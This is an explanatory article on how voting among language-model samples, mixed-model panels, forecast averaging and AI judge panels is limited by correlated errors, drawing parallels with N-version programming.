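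A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer without interacting, and methods that look for disagreement then have little to detect. Althoubi describes a test by Tan and colleagues (2025) of a detector that flags answers when a model's samples differ in meaning. The detector performed well when the samples disagreed, but worse than chance on errors that all fifteen samples shared.

Agreement among answers may be more useful for reducing the number of samples needed than for improving the final answer. Bahuguna tested a rule that draws eight samples, returns the leading answer if at least six agree, and otherwise votes over 64. For Qwen, this rule was nearly as accurate as always using 64 samples (0.368 against 0.369), while using about 40 on average. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods that let confidence scores override the vote, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

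### One model with three different inputs

One way to get more varied votes from a single model is to change what it sees. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify speakers in recordings of American city council meetings as officials or members of the public. They ran it at temperature 0, where identical inputs should produce identical answers, so repeating a question would have added nothing. Instead, they gave the model three kinds of input for each speaker:

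- **Fixed examples.** The model hears the speaker and five labelled clips from a fixed pool.
- **Nearby speakers.** The labelled clips come from the four people who first spoke closest in time to the speaker in the same meeting. The labels are the model's own earlier classifications, which it revises over three passes.
- **Window.** The model hears three consecutive speakers and classifies the middle one, with its earlier labels for the other two.

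The timing helps because council business and public comment tend to happen in separate blocks. Liu and colleagues compared the classifications with the consensus of three human annotators for 1,761 speakers.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 84.7% |
| Nearby speakers | 86.7% |
| Window | 85.2% |
| Majority vote | 87.7% |

The vote was more accurate than any single input. Between 24% and 30% of the errors with each input were unique to it, so the other two votes overruled them. If the errors had been independent, the same three accuracies would have given a majority accuracy of 94.3%, a gain of 8.8 points over the average input. The actual gain was 2.2 points, about a quarter of that.

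Some of the shared errors probably come from the design. The nearby-speakers method starts from labels that the fixed examples produced, and the window uses labels from the nearby-speakers method, so a mistake can pass from one input to the next. The model and recordings are also the same throughout.

The vote was right on about 18 more speakers than the best single input, a small difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.097), although the vote was clearly better than the fixed examples or the window alone. Liu and colleagues chose the majority rule using the same labelled speakers on which they report these accuracies. When they split the meetings in half at random, the vote was right on 87.8% of speakers in one half and 87.4% in the other, so this choice seems to have mattered little. They compared the vote with only one answer per input, so several samples from the nearby-speakers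 input, at a higher temperature, might have done as well.

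## Voting across different models

The models in a mixed panel usually differ in accuracy, whereas repeated samples from one model are all equally accurate. Weaker models sometimes outvote the best one when it is right (dilution) and sometimes when it is wrong (cancellation). Whether the panel's vote is more accurate than its best model depends on these two effects.

### Dilution and cancellation

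Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions independently, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. A majority vote overrules the strong model when both weaker models disagree with it. This turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081, and a wrong answer into a right one with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.9 − 0.081 + 0.049 = 0.868. This is about ten points above the models' average accuracy (0.767) but below the strong model's, even though the errors are uncorrelated.

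For the vote to help, the corrections have to outnumber the reversals. If the best member has accuracy p and the two others have accuracy q, this requires (1−p)q² to exceed p(1−q)², or

q/(1−q) > √(p/(1−p)).

A model with p = 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, so the other two models need odds better than 3 to 1, which means an accuracy above 0.75. The accuracy threshold is 0.67 for p = 0.8 and 0.91 for p = 0.99.

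More weak members can make up for this if they are independent. With four models at 0.7 alongside the one at 0.9, the majority is right 89.0% of the time, and with six, 91.1%. Correlation removes this benefit. If the two weaker models in the panel of three always give the same answer, they decide every vote and the panel's accuracy is 0.7. Depending on how their errors overlap, models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 can have a majority accuracy anywhere from 0.65 to 1. It reaches 1 when no two models ever fail on the same question.

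*RAL2M* (2026), a paper on automated service systems, cites several studies in which voting did little better than the strongest model alone, and others in which weaker but highly correlated models outvoted a strong one.

With more than two possible answers, two weaker models outvote the best one only if they choose the same wrong answer. If all three disagree, the panel needs a tie-breaking rule. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) uses the answer to which the three models assign the highest average probability. Two of its models, Llama-3-8b and ModernBERT, gave different answers on 14.2% of the test examples. When those two agree, they form a majority, so the panel's answer can differ from Llama's on at most 14.2% of examples, and its accuracy can exceed Llama's by at most 14.2 percentage points. The two models disagreed on only 4.1% of examples in one task and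 on 26.8% in another, so this limit varies by task.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Accuracy ranged from 0.577 for Cohere's Command R to 0.905 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an average of 0.746. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, about ten points above the average and six points below the best model. The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models.

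At least one model was right on 300 of the questions (98.4%). The vote was right on 257, so on the other 43 at least one model had the correct answer but the vote did not select it.

This result reflects overlapping errors as well as dilution. If 15 models with these accuracies had made their errors independently, a majority would have been right on at least 98% of the questions, and the vote would have easily beaten Gemini. But when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong votes were seldom split. For example, when the correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", the models tended to choose a more concrete option.

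The paper concludes that improving reliability requires better models or access to legal sources, because no unsupervised way of combining the answers can recover the correct answers available in the panel. This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. The experiment tested a plain vote of all 15 models, including two that were wrong on more than 40% of the questions, and does not show how well a vote of the best four would have done.

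Comparing the vote with Gemini is fair here because a developer could probably have identified Gemini as the best model beforehand. Gemini was significantly more accurate than each of the other models, and the models' ranking was largely the same across areas of law. The next three models, with accuracies from 0.856 to 0.869, were statistically indistinguishable.

### Small models that detect emotions

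Mixed panels have done better in emotion detection. In *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs*, Elgabry and Hamdi (2025) trained five small language models, BERT and four of its relatives (RoBERTa, DistilBERT, DeBERTa and ELECTRA), to sort English tweets into six emotions, using a dataset of about 20,000. Each model gives every emotion a probability. The panel multiplies each probability by that model's score on a separate set of tweets, adds up the results for each emotion, and returns the emotion with the highest total.

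The panel reached a macro F1 score of 93.5%. F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and "macro" means all six emotions count equally. The best larger model, Qwen-1.8B, scored 93.2% after training on the same task, and Falcon-7B scored 91.5%. Elgabry and Hamdi give the panel's total size as 595 million parameters, though the sizes they list for its members add up to 434 million. Both totals are less than a third of Qwen-1.8B's size.

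The comparison does not isolate the benefit of voting. The small models had all their parameters adjusted during training, while the larger ones were trained with a less demanding method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The difference between 93.5% and 93.2% is also small for a test set of about 3,000 tweets. Most importantly, the paper doesn't report how well each small model did alone, so one of them might have matched the panel.

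An earlier study of the same dataset does allow that comparison. Elgabry and Hamdi report that Bárcena Ruiz and Gil Herrera (2025) combined five models from the BERT family by simple majority vote and scored 93.7%. The individual models scored between 89.5% and 92.9%, so the vote beat the best of them by 0.8 points. Two rules that also took each model's past reliability into account scored 93.7% as well.

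| Panel | Vote | Average member | Best member | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, Colombian law (accuracy) | 84.3% | 74.6% | 90.5% | none |
| Bárcena Ruiz and Gil Herrera, emotions (F1) | 93.7% | 90.9% | 92.9% | none |
| Elgabry and Hamdi, emotions (F1) | 93.5% | not reported | not reported | 93.2% |

In the first two rows, the vote beats the average member, but only the emotion panel's vote beats its best member. The emotion models scored within 3.4 points of one another, while the legal models' scores were spread over 33 points. The reported scores do not show which tweets each model got wrong, so it is unknown whether the emotion models also shared fewer errors.

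### Averaged forecasts

When models give probabilities instead of choosing answers, one can average them. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Because the Brier score is a squared error, the crowd-error identity applies to averaged forecasts too.

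*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions with the forecasts of 925 people in a three-month tournament, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. This was an early sign that a crowd of models could forecast about as well as a crowd of people, but 31 questions are too few to rule out a considerable difference.

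Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found a much larger gap between models and people. Douven asked 15 models, without web access, for the probability of statements from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. On 208 statements, the models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266. The market price at the date of the most recent model's training cutoff scored 0.132, so news from after that date does not explain the difference.

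Douven attributes the conflict with the earlier result to the choice of human crowd. The tournament forecasters were volunteers whose predictions were taken at a single point in time, while market traders bet repeatedly and react to news and to one another. This explanation seems plausible, although the earlier study may also have had too few questions to detect a difference.

The models did even worse on 94 statements whose outcomes became known only after every model's training data ended. Their average forecast scored 0.313, worse than always answering 50%. Douven then used 160 older statements to learn a weight for each model, and the weighted combination scored 0.241, better than the plain average and any individual model. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Models with less correlated errors tended to get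 larger weights, whereas accuracy hardly affected the weights.

Douven interprets this as a gain from combining different errors, but part of it may come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. A simple formula based on the difference between two models' forecasts can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, and it scored 0.243, almost as well as the weighted combination. Caution doesn't explain the whole gain, because the weighted combination also gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average.

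Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, gave four recent models the same search results for questions from two real-money prediction markets, and scored their forecasts on 144 of the questions. The best model had a Brier score of 0.217. The average of the four forecasts scored 0.219 and the median 0.215, so pooling made almost no difference. The four models' individual scores averaged 0.225, which is 0.006 worse than the score of the averaged forecast. By the crowd-error identity, this gap equals the variance of the four forecasts, averaged across questions. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, so the forecasts differed too little for averaging to cancel much error.

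The models may have been so similar because they read the same evidence. In cases where models did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never saw as to information they misread. Models that read the same incomplete evidence share the resulting error, as in Dietrich and List's jury. Changing the search service moved one model's score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four models differed by 0.027. Pooling forecasts based on different searches might therefore help more than pooling forecasts from different models, but Tao and colleagues did not test this.

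*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, by researchers at the forecasting company Mantic, reports a more favourable result for mixing models. It compares ways of dividing five forecasts per question among five models, with at most three from any one model. On 113 tournament questions, the best of the 101 possible combinations had two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Every combination used five forecasts, so its advantage did not come from using more of them.

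Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself but the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where constant 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect ones earn 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. The five models were within a few points of one another in accuracy, so the weaker ones diluted the team's accuracy only slightly. But the team was chosen as the best of 101 on the same questions used to score it, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the size of its advantage on new questions is uncertain.

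### Pools of people and models

A model that forecasts less accurately than people can still improve their forecasts. Let A be the average squared error of the better forecast, B that of the weaker one, and C the average product of their errors. A blend that gives the weaker forecast weight w has an average squared error of

(1−w)²A + w²B + 2w(1−w)C.

When w is small, the blend beats the better forecast if C is less than A. Dividing C by √(AB) gives a kind of correlation, which must be below √(A/B). In *ForecastGym*, the market scored 0.176 and the best model 0.217, so the correlation between their errors would have to be below 0.90 for the blend to beat the market.

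That condition can be hard to meet because chance affects all forecasters alike. If the market's forecast is 60%, a model's is 55% and the event doesn't happen, their errors are large and nearly equal, even if both forecasts were reasonable.

Schoenegger and colleagues tried two ways of combining human and machine forecasts. Showing two models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%. But averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than letting the models revise their own.

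*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents search for news independently and a supervising agent resolves their disagreements. The average of the agents' forecasts was hard to beat. A model that read all the forecasts and gave its own final estimate was less accurate than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers.

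On 1,610 questions from active prediction markets, the full system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a blend of the two was more accurate than the price alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect. On the market questions of ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, the blend was no more accurate than the price alone.

Tao and colleagues also found no benefit from blending model forecasts with the market price. The blend scored 0.179, against 0.176 for the price alone. This may not contradict the Bridgewater result, since the difference is tiny and based on only 144 questions. The Bridgewater agents could also run new searches based on what they found, while the four models in *ForecastGym* had a fixed set of search results. A forecaster with its own sources is more likely to make different errors from the market.

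### When mixing models pays

Mixing models is worthwhile when they are similarly accurate, they make different mistakes, and the developer doesn't know which is best. A panel chosen without regard to these conditions seldom meets all of them. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested all 4,060 possible panels of three from 30 models on 356 MMLU-Pro questions. (This is a different Kim from the lead author of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.) In every panel, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong, but the vote was more accurate than the best member in only 10% of the panels.

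It is easy to mistake weakness for useful variety. In Kim's data, panels whose members disagreed more tended to do worse relative to their best member. For any two models,

average error rate = share both wrong + ½ × share on which exactly one is wrong.

Voters A and B from the earlier example were both wrong on 13% of questions, and exactly one was wrong on 34%. Their average error rate is the first figure plus half the second, or 13% + 17% = 30%. A pair can therefore disagree more because one member makes more mistakes. But if the average error rate stays the same, an increase in questions where exactly one member is wrong means fewer questions where both are wrong.

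After adjusting for the accuracy of the best and the average member, Kim found that panels with more shared errors gained less from voting. The rank correlation was −0.43 on MMLU-Pro and −0.55 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But shared errors only weakly predicted which panels would beat their best member. Given one panel that did and one that did not, choosing the one with fewer shared errors would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers who choose members by the information they add, as Turkmen and colleagues propose, have to consider accuracy and overlap together.

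The comparison with the best member also assumes that we know which member is best. When Kim used half of the questions to pick the best member and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of panels instead of 10%. Some of the apparent best member's lead had come from luck on the questions used to choose it.

Old rankings can be even less reliable on new kinds of questions. In Douven's study, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of 15 models on the main set of statements, some of which its training data could have covered. It ranked ninth on the statements resolved after every model's training cutoff, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. In *ForecastGym*, the ranking of the four models depended on which search service supplied their evidence.

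How sure a developer must be of picking the best model before relying on it alone depends on how much accuracy a wrong choice would lose. If three independent models have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, their majority vote is right 86.8% of the time. A single model is right 90% of the time if the developer picks the strong one and 70% otherwise, so the developer needs at least an 84% chance of picking the strong model to do as well as the vote. If the two weaker models always agree, the vote is right only 70% of the time, which is worse than picking a model at random.

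## When every member of a panel is wrong at once

When every member of a panel gets a question wrong, changing the weights or the voting rule cannot produce the right answer. The share of such questions is the all-wrong rate, β, so any method that chooses among the members' answers can have an accuracy of at most 1 − β.

### The ceiling

The limit applies to any method that returns an answer one of the members gave. Besides votes, this includes routers, which send each question to the model that seems most likely to get it right, and cascades, which try a cheap model first and use a stronger one only if its answer seems unreliable. Chen gives a short proof that none of these methods can have an accuracy above 1−β. All the members' answers are wrong on a share β of the questions, so the method must be wrong on those too. At best, it picks a right answer on all the remaining questions, where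 at least one member is right.

If the best single member has accuracy a, the most that such a method can add is

(1−β) − a = (1−a) − β,

which is the best member's error rate minus the all-wrong rate. For the 15 models that answered questions on Colombian law, a was 90.5% and β was 1.6%, so a perfect chooser would have gained 7.9 points over the best model. The majority vote lost six points instead. A low β leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't tell anyone which answer to pick.

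A method that produces a new answer can be right even when every member of the panel is wrong. If two models estimate a quantity at 90 and 110 and the true value is 100, both are wrong but their average is right.

### Why pairwise correlation does not determine β

β can't be larger than the share of questions that any two members both get wrong. Voters A and B from the earlier example were both wrong on 26 of 200 questions, so β is at most 13% for any panel that includes them. Now add a third voter, C, who is also right 70% of the time and whose errors have the same correlation of 0.19 with A's and with B's. C may be wrong on all 26 of those questions or on none of them.

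| | All three wrong (β) | Exactly two wrong | Ceiling | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C shares all 26 errors | 13% | 0% | 87% | 87% |
| C shares none of them | 0% | 39% | 100% | 61% |

Comparing any two voters gives the same numbers in both rows. The panel with the higher ceiling has the less accurate vote because its wrong votes come in pairs, as in Kaniovski's worst case.

Even a correlation of zero does not determine β. Chen describes three voters who are each wrong half the time and whose errors look independent when any two voters are compared. All three may be wrong together on 25% of questions or on none, whereas full independence would give 12.5%.

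### A cause that affects every voter

Suppose three voters answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose also that a fifth of each voter's errors come from a shared cause that makes all three wrong at once, such as an outdated fact in a source they all learned from. The shared cause affects 1% of questions. On the other 99%, the voters err independently with probability 0.04/0.99 = 0.0404, so each voter's overall error rate is still 5%.

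The majority is wrong whenever the shared cause is present, and also when at least two voters err by themselves:

0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.0404² − 2 × 0.0404³) = 0.0147.

With fully independent errors, the result would be 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ = 0.0073, about half as much.

| Majority error | 1 voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5% | 0.73% | 0.12% | 0.003% | 0 |
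| One fifth from a shared cause | 5% | 1.47% | 1.06% | 1.001% | 1% |

Five voters remove nearly all the error that voting can remove here, and no number of voters gets below 1%.

Average accuracy makes this panel look better protected against shared errors than it is. Its vote is right 98.5% of the time, compared with 99.3% if its members erred independently. On a 200-question test, that is about three errors instead of one or two, a difference that could easily be chance. The error correlation, 0.19, is also too low to look alarming.

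The all-wrong rates are much further apart. A designer who assumes independence would multiply the error rates and expect all three voters to fail together on 0.05³ = 0.0125% of questions, or one in 8,000. With the shared cause, they fail together on about one in 99, which is about eighty times as often. This is the rate that matters if the voters are there to catch one another's mistakes.

### Sixty-seven models

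Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 provider families, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open-weight models. On the 330 MATH-500 problems that all of them answered, the best model was right 83.6% of the time. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, so the ceiling is 94.8%. The one-factor model predicted an all-wrong rate of only 2.1%. The observed rate is about 2.5 times that, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4 for the ratio.

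Treating all pairs of models alike does not explain the gap. When Chen gave each pair its own latent correlation, the prediction rose only to 2.3%. A different statistical model that makes extreme joint failures more likely predicted 2.6%, still half the observed rate. The ratio of observed to predicted failures also grew with the size of the panel, from 1 for two models, where the fit guarantees a match, to 2.5 for all 67. The shared-cause example has the same pattern because independent failures are less likely to coincide across a larger panel, so a cause that affects every voter matters more.

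| | Models | Questions | Best model | Ceiling | β | Observed β ÷ predicted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% | 2.5 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% | 3.1 |
| Science, multiple choice (GPQA Diamond) | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% | – |

On a harder set of 298 mathematics problems, the ratio was 8.3, although the models failed together slightly less often (β was 4.4%). The average latent correlation was also lower, which made the prediction much smaller and raised the ratio. With the same latent correlation as on MATH-500, the ratio would have been 3.3.

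An earlier experiment with 15 of the newer models gave a β of 3.3% on a mix of easier benchmarks and 3.0% on MMLU-Pro. These rates are 30 and 6 times what the one-factor model predicts, but Chen says both ratios are overstated because the calculation used ρ instead of r.

These estimates rest on few shared failures, 17 on MATH-500 and five in programming. A wrong answer key, or a grading program that rejects an unusual format, would also make every model look wrong. If six of the 17 MATH-500 failures were of this kind, β would be 3.3% instead of 5.2%. Such errors are less likely in the programming result, because Chen kept only problems for which a known correct solution passed the tests. The 67-model pool leaves out separate "thinking" versions of models, so the estimates may overstate how often the strongest available systems fail together.

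### Why multiple-choice questions have a higher ceiling

For every GPQA Diamond question, at least one of the 52 models answered correctly. But each question has only four options, so a panel this size would nearly always produce at least one right answer by guessing alone, as would a large set of samples from one model.

Chen tested the effect of format by giving 18 models the same questions without the options. Five AI judges compared each answer with the key, and a majority vote decided whether it was correct. On the 79 questions with complete results, all 18 models were wrong on ten, or 12.7%. Requiring all the judges to accept an answer raised the count to 19, and requiring only one lowered it to three. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the grading, but all the models missed some questions under all three rules. The comparison with the multiple-choice results is also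 inexact because that panel had more models, and each additional model is another chance of a right answer.

Chen concludes that a question's format, not its subject, determines whether joint failure is the main obstacle. Guessing also makes the multiple-choice ceiling less meaningful, because lucky guesses count towards it but a router cannot predict which model will guess correctly.

The methods that Chen tried came nowhere near the accuracy of a perfect chooser, which would have beaten the best of the 15 models by 4.4 points on the easier mix of benchmarks. A simple trained router gained 0.5 points, not distinguishable from zero, and two more elaborate routers did worse than the best model. GPT-5-mini, given each question and a summary of every model's strengths, chose the same model every time. Across all 455 possible panels of three, the majority vote was on average 2 points less accurate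 than the panel's best member on the mix and 10 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro.

Combining different models worked better when they were similarly accurate. Chen used six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, and compared the combined answer of three different models with that of three samples from the best one. The different models had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the samples, and their combined answer was 2.7 points more accurate on average. On MATH-500, where the models were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

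### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

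The case for the method rested on the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

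The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 127 such cases. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where independence would imply less than one.

Voting still helped. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report an average of about 700 failures per million inputs for a single program and 40 for a system of three. If the programs had failed independently, the system of three would have averaged about one. No input caused more than eight programs to fail, so a vote of all 27 would have been right every time, but hardly anyone could afford to write 27 versions of a program.

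Some of the shared failures occurred because programmers had misunderstood the same thing. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. But Knight and Leveson also found programs that failed together because of seemingly unrelated mistakes that happened to affect the same difficult inputs.

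Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson's reply quotes them as arguing that the student programmers had followed no proper development method and that the programs were too small and too lightly tested. The critics also pointed to their own study, in which only one pair among 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates existed, and that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. They added that a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

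The reply is convincing on independence, but the critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. One of them argued that a vote returns a wrong result only if the failing programs produce similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson objected that a system with no majority has also failed. That is true of a missile launcher, but a plurality vote among AI models can still pick the right answer when the wrong answers differ from one another.

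The same distinction matters for AI-written code. In Chen's experiment, a program had to pass every test for its problem. Eighteen programs could all fail, each on different tests, and a vote on each output might still be right on every test. This would not break the ceiling, because at least one program would have the right output on each test.

### Inputs that are harder for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separately written programs fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so the share of programs that would fail varies by input. This is the per-question model with programs in place of voters. Programs drawn at random therefore fail independently only if practically every input is equally hard.

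Variation in difficulty can matter even when no input is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. A single program fails on average twice in 10,000 runs. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but it takes 17 because difficulty varies. Adding more programs would keep lowering the failure rate toward zero, because no input makes more than half of the programs fail.

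Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to programs written by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. Suppose programs written by one method fail 10% of the time on half of the inputs and never on the rest. Two such programs both fail on 0.5% of inputs, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. If programs written by a second method fail only on the other half, a program from each method will never fail on the same input. Methods with opposite weaknesses can therefore produce fewer shared failures than independent ones.

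It is harder to establish whether real development methods differ this much. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used separately developed software in several aircraft, but that their certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements. The review found no reports of catastrophic software failures in systems with diverse programs, but it also found too little data to say how much the diversity had contributed.

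### How many questions it takes to estimate β

A short test can miss a rare joint failure. If β is 1%, a test of 200 questions has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of containing no question that every member gets wrong. Ruling out a β of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 questions without a joint failure, and ruling out 0.1% or more takes 2,995. The number of questions needed is about 3/β.

Littlewood and colleagues give corresponding figures for a safety system that must respond to emergencies. To be 99% confident that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need to observe about 4,600 demands without a failure. To be equally confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000, they need about 46,000 such demands.

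Measuring β accurately takes more questions than ruling out a large value. Precision depends mainly on the number of joint failures in the test, and it takes about 100 to get a margin of error of 20% of β. That means 2,000 questions if β is 5% and 10,000 if it is 1%. Chen's 17 failures on MATH-500 give a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Chen proposes using the lower end of such an interval to decide whether a router is worth building. With β at least 3.0%, no router could be right on more than 97.0% of questions, which is 13.4 points above the best model. That limit is too high to rule much out. The test is more useful when the best model is already close to the limit. It requires labelled answers to count the questions that every model gets wrong, although Chen at one point describes it as needing none.

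Testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the reliability that aviation demands. The target is usually at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and by the same arithmetic, showing that a system meets it would take about 340,000 years of operation without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments also cannot establish that programs fail independently at this level.

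These sample sizes also assume that the test questions are typical of those the panel will face and that the panel stays the same. To be cautious, Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program as new after every repair and counting only the failure-free operation since then. Similarly, replacing or updating a model in an AI panel can raise β, so after such a change the earlier test no longer gives a safe upper limit. Adding a model can only lower β or leave it unchanged.

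## Panels of AI judges

Many AI outputs, such as essays, summaries and chat replies, have no single right answer, so developers often use another model to grade them. This judge may compare an answer with a reference answer, pick the better of two answers, or give a score. In a judge panel, several models grade the same output without seeing one another's verdicts. A program then takes the majority of yes-or-no verdicts, or the mean or median of the scores. A judge counts as right when its verdict matches that of human graders, so two judges have correlated errors if they tend to disagree with the human graders on the same items.

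### Why researchers proposed panels

In 2024, most evaluations relied on one large judge, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, which was expensive and tended to favour its own answers. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using three smaller models from different companies instead: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Running all three cost about an eighth as much as running GPT-4 Turbo alone.

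In one test, each judge decided whether a model's answer to a factual question contained the reference answer. The table shows how well the judges agreed with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
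| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions. It narrowly beat its best member on two of them and narrowly lost to Haiku on the third. It also did best at ranking chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.917 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbot replies, compared with 0.883 for its two best members.

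The panel's lead over GPT-4 depended partly on the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed most of the gap. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse.

Verga and colleagues also wanted to reduce favouritism. On one dataset, each judge model scored itself more generously than any other judge did. The researchers compared every judge's scores with human scores and measured how much the difference varied from one graded model to another. The standard deviation was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge.

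### When a judge shares a model's mistakes

A judge can overrate a model without favouring it if both give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues showed this using the multiple-choice data in which they had measured shared errors. They made the most accurate model from each company or architecture a judge and graded the other models against its answers.

The judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. Relative to its true score, a graded model therefore gains a point whenever both choose the same wrong option and loses one whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. The table shows these effects for a judge with 80% accuracy that grades two models on 100 questions.

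| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 77 |
| Only the judge right | 25 | 3 |
| Only the graded model right | 5 | 13 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 5 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 64% | 82% |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 4 points and underrates the stronger one by 8, so the measured gap between them is 18 points instead of 30. A model that was always right would score 80%, because the judge is right 80% of the time.

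Kim and colleagues found that every judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself and gave too little credit to more accurate ones. In several cases, the inflation was much larger for models from the judge's own company, as one would expect if related models share more wrong answers. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and graded model against known correct answers.

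The same problem arises when a panel's majority answer is used as the answer key and most of the judges choose the same wrong option. Giving the judges a reference answer, as Verga and colleagues did, removes much of this problem because the judges no longer need to know the answer themselves.

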